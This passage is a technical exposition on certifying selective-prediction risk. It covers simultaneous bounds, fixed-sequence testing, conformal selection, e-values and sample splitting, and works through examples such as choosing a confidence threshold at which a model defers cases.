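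The refinement does not raise the failure probability above δ, because B* is correct whenever B is correct at every threshold. It tightens the bound where B rises by more than one error per additional kept case. A tight bound at one threshold can therefore improve the bounds at slightly more permissive thresholds, but not at those where the system keeps many more cases.

The method also applies to outlier detection, where the calibration set contains only normal cases and a false discovery is a normal case flagged as an outlier. The p-values of real outliers have an unknown distribution, so for the proof, Song and colleagues replace them with imaginary p-values that complete the known joint distribution. This can only increase the count of false discoveries, but it treats the whole batch as normal, which makes the bound looser than necessary. To tighten it, they estimate an upper limit on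 the number of normal cases from how many p-values are large, because a batch with more normal cases than this limit would have more large p-values.

In a simulated outlier-detection test, each batch had 900 normal cases and 100 outliers, and the calibration set had 1,000 cases. With both improvements, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, above the guaranteed 90%. Limiting the number of normal cases helped more when the batch contained more outliers.

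### The drug–target experiment

Song and colleagues tested the selection method on the DAVIS data set, which records how strongly drugs bind to proteins involved in disease. They used 20% of its 30,060 drug–target pairs to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and the remaining 60%, about 18,000, as the new batch. A selected pair counted as correct if its binding strength exceeded the 80th percentile of the training pairs with the same target.

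In 92 of 100 random splits, the bound was above the true error share at every threshold. With 100 splits, the standard error is about three percentage points, so this is consistent with the promised 90%.

Song and colleagues also simulated an analyst who wants to select at least 5% of the pairs. The analyst uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which chooses a p-value threshold so that the error share is at most a given level on average. The analyst starts with a level of 5% and raises it in steps of five percentage points until the selection is large enough. The final level tended to be lower than the true error share, because the procedure's guarantee does not account for this search. The simultaneous bound stayed above the true share but was conservative at the chosen point, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

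### Population risk and one batch

The FDP describes the cases in one batch, whereas selective risk describes the population. If a system has a true selective risk of 4% and keeps 50 cases from a batch, there is about a one-in-three chance that more than 5% of those cases are wrong. A certificate that selective risk is at most 5% would be correct, but it would not guarantee that at most 5% of the cases kept from that batch are wrong.

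Song and colleagues calculate how much the batch adds to the uncertainty. The variance of F(t) is approximately

t(1 − t) × (1/n + 1/m).

The calibration set contributes 1/n and the batch 1/m. With n = 1,000 and t = 2.1%, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points for a batch of 100, 0.64 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.45 for an unlimited batch. An unlimited batch corresponds to the population's joint error rate, so the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the calibration set.

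A laboratory choosing one list of compounds to test needs the batch bound, while a hospital that fixes a threshold and uses it for years needs the population bound. If the hospital applied the batch method to every month's patients with the same calibration set, each month's bound would hold with probability 90%, but an unlucky calibration set could make the bounds fail in many months.

The hospital can also use the same simulation. In an appendix, Song and colleagues simulate n independent uniform numbers to obtain p-values that are valid for the calibration set at hand, with probability at least 1 − δ. Applying this method to the scores of the errors gives an exact simultaneous band for the population's joint error rate. To bound selective risk, the user must also allow for uncertainty in coverage, as with the DKW band.

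The average FDP over batches can be low even when the nonempty selections are bad, because an empty selection counts as zero. Similarly, a procedure that rarely issues a certificate can have a low error rate even if the certificates it issues are often wrong. In an example from Sesia and Svetnik, a procedure selects nobody in 90 of 100 groups of patients, and every patient it selects in the other ten suffers the event, yet the average FDP is only 10%. Their average-type procedure therefore selects nobody unless it estimates at least a 90% chance of selecting someone. They also prove that when an empty selection is unlikely, controlling the average FDP is nearly equivalent to controlling the expected selective risk.

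### Simultaneous bands for ROC curves

Researchers built simultaneous bands for receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves long before these methods appeared. An ROC curve shows how well a score separates two classes by plotting the share of positives above each threshold against the share of negatives above it. If correct cases are the positives and errors are the negatives, the ROC curve contains most of the information in a risk-coverage curve. At 60% coverage in the running example, the system keeps 65.1% of the correct cases and 19.1% of the errors.

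Macskassy and Provost (2004), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, tested how often 95% bands contained entire new curves. They used a decision tree and a large data set on forest cover, and based each curve on 12,500 cases. Bands made by joining pointwise intervals contained between 0.2% and 43% of the new curves, depending on the method.

To make a fixed-width band, the user shifts the whole curve diagonally up and down, far enough to contain 95% of resampled curves from end to end. This band contained 95.8% of curves. A band based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, with separate margins for the two shares, contained 97.4%. With 625 cases per curve, these figures fell to 47% and 40%. The fixed-width band was also fitted to many samples from a pool of 125,000 cases, an advantage that few users have.

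Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, used simulated scores so that they knew the true curve. They built each band from a single sample, which they resampled 1,000 times. The fixed-width band contained the true curve close to the intended 90% of the time, except in very small samples and in some large samples with a weak score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band was generally too wide. A third band, which assumes normally distributed scores, failed at the low end of the curve.

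A future curve is harder to contain than the true curve, because the observed and future curves both vary around the true one. For samples of equal size, Macskassy and colleagues widen the band by a factor of √2, the same increase that Song and colleagues' variance formula gives when m = n. On nine real data sets, the widened bands contained an average of 85% of future curves when the models were trained on 100 cases and 87% when they were trained on 2,500.

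They excluded a tenth data set, on which containment was often zero. They suggest that its small minority class, about 4% of the cases, may be the cause. For selective risk, errors are the minority class, so a system that is rarely wrong poses the same difficulty even with a large calibration set.

The fixed-width band is also too wide at the ends of the curve, and future curves that escape it usually do so in the middle. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines* (2018) reports that its bootstrap bands contain the curve about 90% of the time, as intended, but counts only the part where the share of negatives is between 1% and 99%. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) also excludes both ends. It draws normal vectors directly from an estimated covariance matrix, which is equivalent to using shared random weights. Its guarantee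 holds only in large samples. In the running example, 1% of the errors is about one error, so removing the lower end would exclude roughly the most confident tenth of cases.

One idea from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band carries over well to risk-coverage curves: treating errors and correct cases as separate samples. Let π be the overall error rate, E(θ) the share of errors that the system keeps, and A(θ) the share of correct cases that it keeps. Then

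R(θ) = πE(θ) / (πE(θ) + (1 − π)A(θ)).

The user can apply the DKW inequality to E with the 110 errors and to A with the 890 correct cases, and use an exact binomial bound for π. If each of the three bounds gets a third of δ = 0.10, the resulting bound at 60% coverage is 7.2%, compared with 10.0% for the better of the two earlier DKW bands and 6.9% for Berk–Jones. The margin for E is 12.4 percentage points, but multiplying it by an error rate of at most 13% reduces it to 1.6 points on the joint error rate. This band is valid at any sample size and requires no simulation.

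## Certifying one chosen point without a band

A user with a fixed 5% risk target needs to know only whether the selective risk at a threshold exceeds 5%. A simultaneous band also bounds how large the risk is at every threshold. A procedure that tests only whether the risk exceeds the target can often certify more coverage from the same labels.

### Thresholds as hypotheses

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. Before calibration, the user fixes α, δ and a list of thresholds. For each threshold θ on the list, the user tests the hypothesis that θ is unsafe, R(θ) > α. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies θ.

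The evidence against the hypothesis is a p-value. If the system keeps m calibration cases and errs on k of them, the exact binomial p-value is

p(θ) = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k),

the chance that a system with a true risk of exactly α would make so few errors. At an unsafe threshold, p(θ) is at most δ with probability at most δ. The p-value and the exact binomial bound come from the same equation, so p(θ) ≤ δ exactly when the bound at level δ is at most α.

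The family-wise error rate is the probability of certifying at least one unsafe threshold. If a procedure keeps this rate at or below δ, every threshold it certifies is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can pick any of them, even by comparing them on the same calibration data. The Bonferroni correction does this by certifying every threshold with p(θ) ≤ δ/K, which gives the same result as the list of K bounds at level δ/K. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend less conservative procedures.

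### Testing in a fixed order

In fixed-sequence testing, the user orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration labels, then tests each in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first that fails. The table shows this procedure on the running example, starting at 100 kept cases and moving towards higher coverage.

| Cases kept | Errors | p-value for a 5% target | Fixed order, level 0.10 | Bonferroni, level 0.01 |
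|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.037 | certified | no |
| 200 | 2 | 0.002 | certified | certified |
| 300 | 5 | 0.002 | certified | certified |
| 400 | 9 | 0.004 | certified | certified |
| 500 | 12 | 0.003 | certified | certified |
| 600 | 21 | 0.050 | certified | no |
| 700 | 31 | 0.28 | fails, stop | no |
| 800 | 46 | 0.85 | not tested | no |

The walk certifies 60% coverage, whereas the Bonferroni correction stops at 50%. It does so without dividing δ, and the proof is short.

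1. Let θ* be the first threshold in the chosen order whose true risk exceeds α. Nobody knows which one it is, but the order and the true risks determine it, so the calibration labels cannot change it. If there is no such threshold, a false certificate is impossible.
2. The walk stops at its first failure. To certify any unsafe threshold, it must therefore have passed the test at θ*.
3. The test at θ* passes with probability at most δ.

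As in the argument for the joint error rate, only the bound at a single unknown threshold matters. That argument required the risk to be monotone, but this one lets selective risk rise and fall in any way after θ* because testing stops at the first failure. SGR's binary search lacks this protection because it continues after a failed test.

The family-wise error rate equals the probability that the test at θ* passes. If the true risk at θ* is just above α, this probability is close to δ, the highest failure probability the user allows. Bonferroni's error rate is usually far below δ.

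The thresholds must be fixed scores, not ranks, because with ranks the position of the first unsafe threshold could change from sample to sample. Balaji's fix for ranks chosen in advance relies on the union bound and does not apply here.

### When the correction is free

In the running example, the pointwise 90% bounds are below the 5% target up to 600 kept cases and above it from 700 onwards. An uncorrected search of those bounds for the highest coverage that meets the target would also have given 60%. When the bounds cross the target only once, fixed-sequence testing gives the same answer as the uncorrected search, but with a valid guarantee.

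If the bounds cross more than once, testing in order can miss a coverage level that Bonferroni would certify. Suppose one of the two errors among the first 200 cases had ranked slightly higher, so that the first 100 contained both. The other rows would not change, but the first p-value would be 0.118 and the walk would end without certifying anything. Bonferroni would still have certified 50% coverage.

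The user can protect against an unlucky start by dividing δ between several starting points. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme, sequential graphical testing, which transfers a threshold's share of δ to other thresholds once it is certified. For example, a user could assign 0.05 each to the thresholds at 100 and 300 kept cases, and transfer each certified threshold's share to the next threshold. With the original data, the first share moves from 100 to 300, where it is added to the second, and testing again reaches 60%. With two errors in the first 100 cases, the threshold at 100 is not certified, so testing from 300 uses only 0.05. It reaches 50% but fails at 60%, where the p-value is 0.0501.

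None of these procedures lets the user change the target risk α after seeing the p-values. If the true risk rises with coverage, a 4% target has a different first unsafe threshold from a 5% target, and the test at each of those thresholds can go wrong with probability 10%. A user who was free to change the target could choose one whose test went wrong. The walk therefore supports the claim that selective risk at 60% coverage is at most 5%, but not the pointwise bound of 4.67% in that row, even though the p-value and the bound were calculated from the same counts.

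Angelopoulos and colleagues compared testing with a uniform bound in a simulation with 5,000 data points and 1,000 candidate settings. At a 20% target, the uniform bound certified no settings, while fixed-sequence testing and Bonferroni each certified some. The uniform bound does poorly partly because, as they suggest, it solves a harder problem than risk control requires. It is also a relative-deviation inequality, a type with large constants, and their calculations for a related task show that it remains very conservative until there are about 100,000 cases. Sharper bands come much closer on the running example. The lowest Berk–Jones bound in the ten rows is 5.7%, just above the target that the walk certifies at 60% coverage.

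### Where the walk should start

The first threshold tested must keep at least as many cases as the certification floor, which is 45 for a 5% target at δ = 0.10. The most cautious threshold may keep fewer. If it keeps 20, the p-value is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 even when none of them is an error, so a walk that starts there stops immediately, whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

Starting at the floor is also risky, because a single error ends the walk. A test that allows one error needs 77 kept cases. If the true risk among the most confident cases is 1%, the first test passes 64% of the time with 45 kept cases, 74% with 100 and 98% with 200. A later start makes the first test easier to pass, provided the risk there is still well below the target, but if the start is too late, the risk may already be too high.

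In an ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that kept fewer than 25 calibration cases. With their target of 15% and δ = 0.10, a threshold needs at least 15 cases to pass the test, and with 25 cases it can pass with at most one error.

Balaji turned the choice of start into a procedure called FS-floor, for use with small calibration sets:

1. Take the thresholds from the training data used to fit the score. They are the scores that keep 2%, 4%, and so on up to 100% of the training cases. Each training case is scored by a model fitted without it, since scores on a model's own training cases tend to be too optimistic.
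2. Compute the certification floor at the full level δ and multiply it by a constant c. Start at the first threshold expected to keep at least that many calibration cases.
3. Test in order of increasing coverage, at level δ each time, and return the last threshold that passes before the first failure.

The calibration data affect neither the thresholds nor the starting point, so the proof above applies. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% target, c = 2 starts the walk at 10% coverage, as in the worked example. With c = 1, the walk would start at 6%, where about 60 kept cases would have to be free of errors.

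To choose c, Balaji simulates scores from two normal distributions, one for correct answers and one for errors. The simulation uses the error rate and ranking quality measured on the training data, and the planned number of calibration cases. Balaji tries c = 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 and keeps the value with the highest simulated coverage. If real scores are not normal, the chosen start may be poor, but the guarantee still holds.

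Balaji compared FS-floor with the Bonferroni rule on 21 model–signal pairs (seven language models with three confidence scores each). The targets were fractions of each model's overall error rate. The table gives averages over the pairs, with 1,000 random splits per pair.

| Target, relative to overall error rate | Coverage, Bonferroni | Coverage, FS-floor | Splits with a certificate, Bonferroni | Splits with a certificate, FS-floor |
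|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| equal | 21.1% | 39.0% | 33% | 50% |
| three quarters | 5.1% | 16.3% | 10% | 28% |
| half | 0.4% | 3.3% | 1% | 7% |

FS-floor had higher coverage than Bonferroni for all 21 pairs at all three targets. When the target was three quarters of the overall error rate, 11 pairs reached an average coverage of 10% with FS-floor, compared with two with Bonferroni. In simulations with a known true risk, FS-floor chose an unsafe threshold at most 5.5% of the time, within the permitted 10%.

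Two simpler rules help explain the gain at the three-quarters target. Shortening the Bonferroni list from 20 sizes to five raised average coverage only from 5% to 7%. Testing only the threshold where FS-floor starts gave 10%, and continuing the walk from there added the remaining six percentage points. However, FS-floor's coverage depends heavily on where it starts. With c = 1 and a target equal to the overall error rate, it averaged 13%, less than Bonferroni's 21%.

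Balaji's unproven walk starts at the first calibration size to pass. It averaged 43% coverage at the same target, only four percentage points more than FS-floor.

### Conformal selection

Fixed-sequence testing limits the probability of a bad threshold. If an average guarantee is enough, the user can keep more cases still. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced in 2023, is a method of this kind for choosing cases from a new batch. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, describe its standard form. For a system that keeps or defers cases, it works as follows:

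1. Give each of the m new cases the p-value (1 + number of calibration errors with a higher score)/(n + 1).
2. Sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.
3. Keep the k cases with the smallest p-values.

These p-values, like those of Song and colleagues, are close to estimated joint error rates. If the user keeps all cases with p-values up to t, about mt of them will be errors, so mt/k estimates the error share among the k kept cases. Step 2 holds this estimate at or below α. The false discovery rate, the average error share over calibration sets and batches, is then at most α.

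Suppose a new batch of 1,000 cases has the same spread of scores as the calibration set, and the errors between ranks 700 and 800 are evenly spaced. With a 5% target, conformal selection keeps about 730 cases, compared with 600 for the fixed-sequence walk. The empirical risk at that point is 4.9%, roughly one error below the target. For roughly half of all calibration sets, the true selective risk at such a point would be above 5%.

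Conformal selection can also be far too cautious with some p-values. Balaji used a p-value whose denominator is the number of calibration errors plus one, instead of n + 1. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then holds the false discovery rate to α times the share of errors in the whole batch. In the running example, that limit is about 0.55% instead of 5%, and the procedure keeps nothing. On Balaji's data, with a target equal to each model's overall error rate, it kept nothing in 74% of runs on average. This result reflects the choice of p-value more than conformal selection in general.

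Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the method from errors to costs between 0 and 1, such as the scaled squared error of a predicted hospital stay. They distinguish two averages. The marginal deployment risk is the average cost per incoming case, with deferred cases counting as zero. For errors, it is the joint error rate averaged over calibration sets. The selective deployment risk is the expected average cost per kept case, which for errors is the false discovery rate. A procedure can keep a few very risky cases and still meet a limit on the marginal risk. A limit on the selective risk is more suitable when the user wants every kept case to be low-risk, although it cannot guarantee this for any single case because it limits only an average.

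### Average control through stability

Conformal selection covers one batch. For a threshold that will stay in use, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* offers a guarantee that holds on average. The method assigns a loss of 1 to a kept error, 0 to a kept correct case and α to a deferred case. The expected loss at a fixed threshold is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. The user chooses the lowest threshold at which the average calibration loss is at most α, which is the naive rule of keeping as many cases as possible while the empirical risk stays within the target.

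The rule is unreliable for a single calibration set, but its loss averaged over calibration sets can be close to the target α. If the new case were added to the n calibration cases, a threshold chosen from all n + 1 would meet the target on them by construction. The user's threshold comes from only n of them, and by exchangeability the missing case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If leaving a case out when choosing the threshold raises the loss on that case by at most β on average, the expected loss on a new case is at most α + β. Running the rule at α − β lowers this bound to α.

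For selective classification with α below one half, the paper proves that

β ≤ 2(1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of ranks that the threshold moves when one case is left out. In the running example, the empirical risk reaches 5% at about 740 kept cases. Removing one kept error there makes room for about ten more cases, so K is about 10 and the bound on β is 0.019.

This figure is on the scale of the loss. To convert it to selective risk, the user must divide it by the coverage:

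P(error on a new case | the system keeps it) ≤ α + β/P(the system keeps it).

At 74% coverage, the guarantee is 7.6%. The paper's corollary on selective accuracy omits the division by coverage, so its stated guarantee is too strong, especially at low coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes the related point that the stability result certifies an expected loss and does not treat selective risk directly as a ratio.

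The bound on β is crude, so the paper estimates β by resampling the calibration set. It does not prove that this estimate is reliable. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90% on kept images, the estimate was 0.006. The uncorrected rule averaged slightly below 90% accuracy, and the corrected rule slightly above. Learn then Test was more conservative, and its results varied more.

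Stability is least plausible, and a correction matters most, when the empirical risk stays close to the target over a long stretch of the curve or touches it in two distant places. Removing one case can then move the threshold by hundreds of ranks. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a guarantee for bounded losses on any finite grid of m values, but it allows the expected loss to exceed the target by an amount of order √((log m)/n). For ten thresholds and 1,000 cases, that is 0.048, about as large as a 5% target.

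### Choosing the level afterwards

All the guarantees so far require a fixed α, but e-variables relax this requirement. An e-variable is a non-negative quantity E, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large E is evidence against the hypothesis, so the user rejects it at level α if E ≥ 1/α.

The user can choose a after seeing E. Whenever they falsely reject, 1/a is at most E, so

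E[1(false rejection)/a] ≤ 1,

where the outer E[·] denotes an average and 1(false rejection) is 1 if a false rejection occurs and 0 otherwise. With a fixed in advance, this is the ordinary statement that a false rejection has probability at most a. Ordinary p-values do not satisfy the inequality for late choices. The smallest level at which a p-value rejects is the p-value itself, and if p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of 1/p is infinite.

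*Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Wang and Ramdas with the first proof of this property and Koning with the proof of its converse: any p-value that remains valid when the level is chosen after seeing the data is the reciprocal of an e-variable. A user who wants this guarantee must therefore use e-variables.

The quantity that the user can choose late depends on the problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents Learn then Test with e-variables as an alternative to p-values. There, the level is the failure probability δ and the target risk is part of the hypothesis, so the user can choose δ late but not the target risk. In conformal selection, the level α is the permitted share of errors, so e-variables let the user choose that share late.

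Zhu and Simeone construct them from weights. A calibration error gets a weight w that rises with its confidence, and a correct calibration case gets almost none. Each new case j gets the weight it would have as an error, and its e-variable is

Eⱼ = (n + 1)wⱼ / (sum of calibration weights + wⱼ).

If the user keeps the k new cases with the largest e-variables, and E₍ₖ₎ is the smallest of these, the declared level is

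α̂ = m/(k E₍ₖ₎).

The user computes α̂ for every k and adopts whichever combination of size and level they prefer. The guarantee is

E[FDP/α̂] ≤ 1,

where the FDP is the error share among the kept cases. The proof bounds the ratio for all k together. Every kept error has an e-variable of at least E₍ₖ₎, so FDP/α̂ is at most the sum of the e-variables of all errors in the batch, divided by m. That quantity does not depend on k, and its average is at most 1.

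*Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) proves the same inequality for knockoffs, a method of selecting explanatory variables. The user can choose a set of variables in any way they like and then calculate the level to declare.

The declared level leaves little margin above the empirical risk, as an example with the simplest weights shows. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance keeps 700 calibration cases, including 31 errors, and 700 of 1,000 new cases. If every calibration error above the threshold has weight 1 and all other calibration cases have weight 0, each kept new case has an e-variable of 1,001/32, or about 31. The declared level is then 4.6%, compared with an empirical risk of 4.4% and a pointwise 90% bound on selective risk of 5.6% at the same threshold.

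The inequality limits only the average ratio of the actual to the declared error share. By Markov's inequality, the actual share is at least ten times the declared level with probability at most 10%, and the guarantee alone supports no stronger statement at δ = 0.10. With a band, the probability that selective risk exceeds its bound anywhere on the curve is at most 10%.

The guarantee also does not imply that the average error share is at most the average declared level. Suppose a procedure declares 2% in half of all runs and makes no errors in them. In the other half it declares 20%, but 40% of the cases it keeps are wrong. The ratios of error share to declared level are 0 and 2, so their average is 1 and the guarantee holds. The average error share is 20%, while the average declared level is 11%, and the error share exceeds the declared level in half of all runs. Zhu and Simeone describe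 α̂ as approximately an upper bound on average, which is reasonable when α̂ varies little between runs. *Axioms for validity* (2026) notes uncertainty over whether the average ratio is the right measure of error for late levels. An alternative is to require that the probability of a false rejection be at most the average level.

In Zhu and Simeone's experiments, the declared level followed the actual error share fairly closely, though the actual share was higher in some runs. Zhu and Simeone also tested a version with a simultaneous bound on the error share at every size, valid with probability 90%. They judged it reliable but overly conservative, because its average ratio of actual error share to declared level was well below 1, while their own method's was closest to 1. This comparison favours their method, which was designed for that measure. A bound that must hold in 90% of runs has to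 lie above the actual error share in most of them, so its average ratio will usually be well below 1.

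## Choosing on one part of the data and certifying on the other

A user can also keep the search from distorting the bound by using different cases for the two jobs:

1. Before looking at any labels, divide the labelled cases at random into a choosing part and a certifying part. Put related cases, such as several records from one patient, in the same part.
2. Explore the choosing part in any way, then fix one score and one threshold.
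3. Count the kept cases and errors in the certifying part, and compute one exact binomial bound at the full level δ.

To see why the bound is valid, suppose the choosing part has turned out in some particular way. The score and the threshold θ̂ are then constants. The certifying cases are still independent draws from the population, so the argument for a threshold fixed in advance applies to them:

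P(R(θ̂) ≤ U(θ̂) | choosing part) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability of a false bound is at most δ for every possible choosing part, so it is also at most δ on average. A misleading choosing part can lead the user to pick a poor threshold, but it cannot raise this probability above δ.

### What the user can choose

Splitting lets the user try anything on the choosing part, which a band for one score does not. They can compare models, prompts and scores, fit a new score to the labels in that part, add a rule that defers every case from one clinic, or pick a point on the curve by eye. They can also change the target. They can report the value of the final bound because it concerns a single fixed threshold, whereas fixed-sequence testing does not allow this.

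The user can also require several risks to stay within their limits, for example at most 5% errors of any kind and at most 1% serious errors among the kept cases. They compute a p-value for each limit and certify the threshold only if the largest is at most δ. They don't need to divide δ among the limits, because a threshold that breaks a limit can be certified only if that limit's p-value is at most δ, which happens with probability at most δ. But each limit needs enough data. At δ = 0.10, the 1% limit needs at least 230 kept cases in the certifying part, even if none has a serious error.

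Certifying that one risk is within its limit does not guarantee that another is. Farzaneh and Simeone simulated a wireless base station that had to keep the average delay within a limit for each of two classes of users. When they certified only one of the delays, the chosen setting exceeded the other limit in 83% or 87% of 100 runs, depending on which delay they had certified. When they tested both together, both delays stayed largely within their limits.

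### The running example

Suppose the user splits the 1,000 cases into two parts of 500, each with about the same proportions as the whole. If they choose the threshold at 60% coverage, the certifying part has 300 kept cases with 10 or 11 errors. With 10 errors, the p-value for a 5% target is 0.112 and the bound is 5.1%, so the threshold just fails. It would have passed with nine errors. If they choose 50% coverage, the certifying part has 250 kept cases with about six errors. The bound is then 4.2%, and the threshold passes.

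Fixed-sequence testing on all 1,000 cases certified 60% coverage, so in this example splitting costs ten percentage points.

Halving the number of kept cases multiplies the standard error by √2, or about 1.41. The choice is also noisier, because at 60% coverage the standard error of the empirical risk is about 1.1 percentage points on the choosing part, compared with 0.75 on the full set. Coverage varies too, with a standard error of 2.2 points for a threshold that keeps 60% of 500 cases. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla mention splitting as an alternative to their bands for prediction sets, and point out that the precision an analyst sees on the choosing part may not recur exactly on new cases.

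The user also gets only one attempt. After the failure at 60% coverage, the 5.1% bound is still valid, and a user who accepts that figure may use the threshold. Moving to 50% coverage and testing again at the full level would reuse the same labels, as would redrawing the random split until a threshold passes.

### Splitting compared with Bonferroni

For K thresholds, the Bonferroni correction computes each bound from all the data at level δ/K, while splitting computes a single bound at level δ from only part of the data. A normal approximation shows when an even split gives the narrower bound.

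Let σ be the standard error of the empirical risk at some threshold when the user has all the data, and let z(δ) be the value that a standard normal variable Z exceeds with probability δ. The Bonferroni margin is z(δ/K)σ. The margin after an even split is z(δ) × √2 σ. The split is therefore narrower when

z(δ/K) > √2 z(δ), or equivalently K > δ / P(Z > √2 z(δ)).

| δ | √2 z(δ) | P(Z > √2 z(δ)) | Split is narrower from |
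|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.035 | K = 3 |
| 0.05 | 2.33 | 0.010 | K = 5 |
| 0.01 | 3.29 | 0.0005 | K = 20 |

At δ = 0.05 and K = 5 the two margins are almost equal. At stricter levels Bonferroni gives the smaller margin, because the normal distribution's tail falls so quickly that dividing an already small δ by K adds little to the margin.

The approximation makes splitting look better than it is when errors are rare. With no errors, the exact bound depends on ln(1/δ)/m, so halving the number of kept cases m has the same effect as squaring δ. Bonferroni also squares δ when K = 1/δ, which moves the break-even point to 10 thresholds at δ = 0.10, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.01. In the running example, both methods need about 90 error-free kept cases in the full set to certify a 5% risk, because splitting needs 45 of them in the certifying part and the list of ten tests each threshold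 at level 0.01.

Where there are more errors, the split bound is lower than the bound for the list of ten, as the approximation predicts. At 60% coverage it is 5.1% compared with 5.7%, and at 50% coverage it is 4.2% compared with 4.5%.

The comparison also leaves out the noise in choosing a threshold. The Bonferroni user sees all ten bounds and can take the best, while the splitting user commits to one threshold based on 500 cases. If the thresholds have a natural order, fixed-sequence testing is a stronger competitor to splitting than Bonferroni, because it needs a margin of only 1.28σ at δ = 0.10.

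### How far below the target to aim

When choosing a threshold, the user should set the limit on empirical risk below 5%. The most permissive threshold with an empirical risk of at most 5% on the choosing part will usually have a true risk close to 5%, and a threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% passes the test at most 10% of the time.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, calculate the highest empirical risk that can still pass. With Hoeffding's inequality and m certifying cases, it is

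α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For a 5% target, δ = 0.10 and 5,000 kept cases, Hoeffding's inequality allows an observed error rate of up to 3.5%. A tighter inequality is used in practice, and for plain error counts the exact binomial test allows about 4.6%. With 300 kept cases, the exact test allows 3%, while Hoeffding's margin is larger than the 5% target.

A threshold whose true risk equals this maximum still fails certification about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing with 300 kept cases, the true risk must be about 2.4%, less than half the target.

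More caution isn't always better, because lower coverage also leaves fewer cases for the test. The next table uses the empirical risks from the running example as the true risks, with 500 cases in the certifying part. The last column multiplies coverage by the chance of passing, which gives the average certified coverage if a failed test counts as zero.

| Coverage | True risk | Cases kept | Most errors that pass | Chance of passing | Average certified coverage |
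|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.00% | 100 | 1 | 74% | 15% |
| 30% | 1.67% | 150 | 3 | 76% | 23% |
| 40% | 2.25% | 200 | 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 50% | 2.40% | 250 | 7 | 75% | 37% |
| 60% | 3.50% | 300 | 9 | 39% | 24% |
| 70% | 4.43% | 350 | 11 | 15% | 10% |

The best choice is 50% coverage. Going lower doesn't make a pass noticeably more likely. A user can make the same kind of table from the choosing part alone. Its risk estimates will be rough, and too low wherever the user has searched for a low point, but these errors affect only the chance of passing, not the guarantee.

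The same calculation helps in choosing the split ratio. With 300 cases for choosing and 700 for certifying, the chance of passing rises from 75% to 86% at 50% coverage, and from 39% to about 50% at 60% coverage. But the choosing part would then have only three or four errors among its 150 most confident cases, which is little evidence to base a choice on. A small choosing part is reasonable for picking one threshold on a familiar score, but comparing many models or scores requires a larger one. The user must settle the ratio before seeing the labels in the certifying part.

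Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, use more data for choosing than for certifying. They select one of 24 language-model configurations by the low end of its scores from a panel of judging models. For each configuration, they propose a floor using 4,000 prompts, then use 2,500 fresh prompts to certify that fewer than 10% of its scores fall below that floor. They set the floor at the 7.5th percentile of the first 4,000 scores instead of the 10th to leave a margin. About 188 of the 2,500 fresh scores should then fall below the floor, and even their strictest test allows about 207.

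Holm's method corrects for the 24 tests by testing the smallest p-value at δ/24, the next at δ/23, and so on until one fails. Over 500 trials, the floor of the selected configuration was correct in 96.4%, compared with the guaranteed 95%, and the procedure certified nothing usable in 2.4%. The certified floor was 1.5 points higher, on a scale of 100, than with simultaneous bounds for all 24 configurations. It was also 1.5 points higher than with the same split and a plain Bonferroni correction, so the improvement seems to come from Holm's method and not from splitting.

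### Testing a few candidates in order

The user can order a few candidate thresholds on the choosing part, rather than commit to one, and then run fixed-sequence testing on the certifying part. The order is fixed given the choosing part, so the usual proof applies.

In the running example, the user could test 50% coverage first and 60% next. The chance of certifying at least 50% is still 75%, and the chance of certifying 60% is now about 39%. Average certified coverage rises from 37% to 41%. But the user can no longer report the value of the bound, only that the risk is within the target.

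Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this combination as split fixed-sequence testing. They needed it for an object detector with three adjustable parameters and three risks, where no order was obviously best. The same problem can arise whenever there are several scores or parameters. With only one score, the natural order of the thresholds is usually good enough, so splitting just wastes data.

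Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, shorten the list before ordering it. Pareto Testing works as follows:

1. On the choosing part, estimate every risk the user wants to limit and every quantity they want to improve, such as coverage or computing cost.
2. Discard each candidate that another one beats on some measure and at least matches on all the others. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier.
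3. Compute p-values on the choosing part, taking the largest if there are several risks, and order the frontier from the smallest to the largest.
4. Compute new p-values on the certifying part and run fixed-sequence testing in that order.
5. Use any certified candidate, for example the one with the lowest cost.

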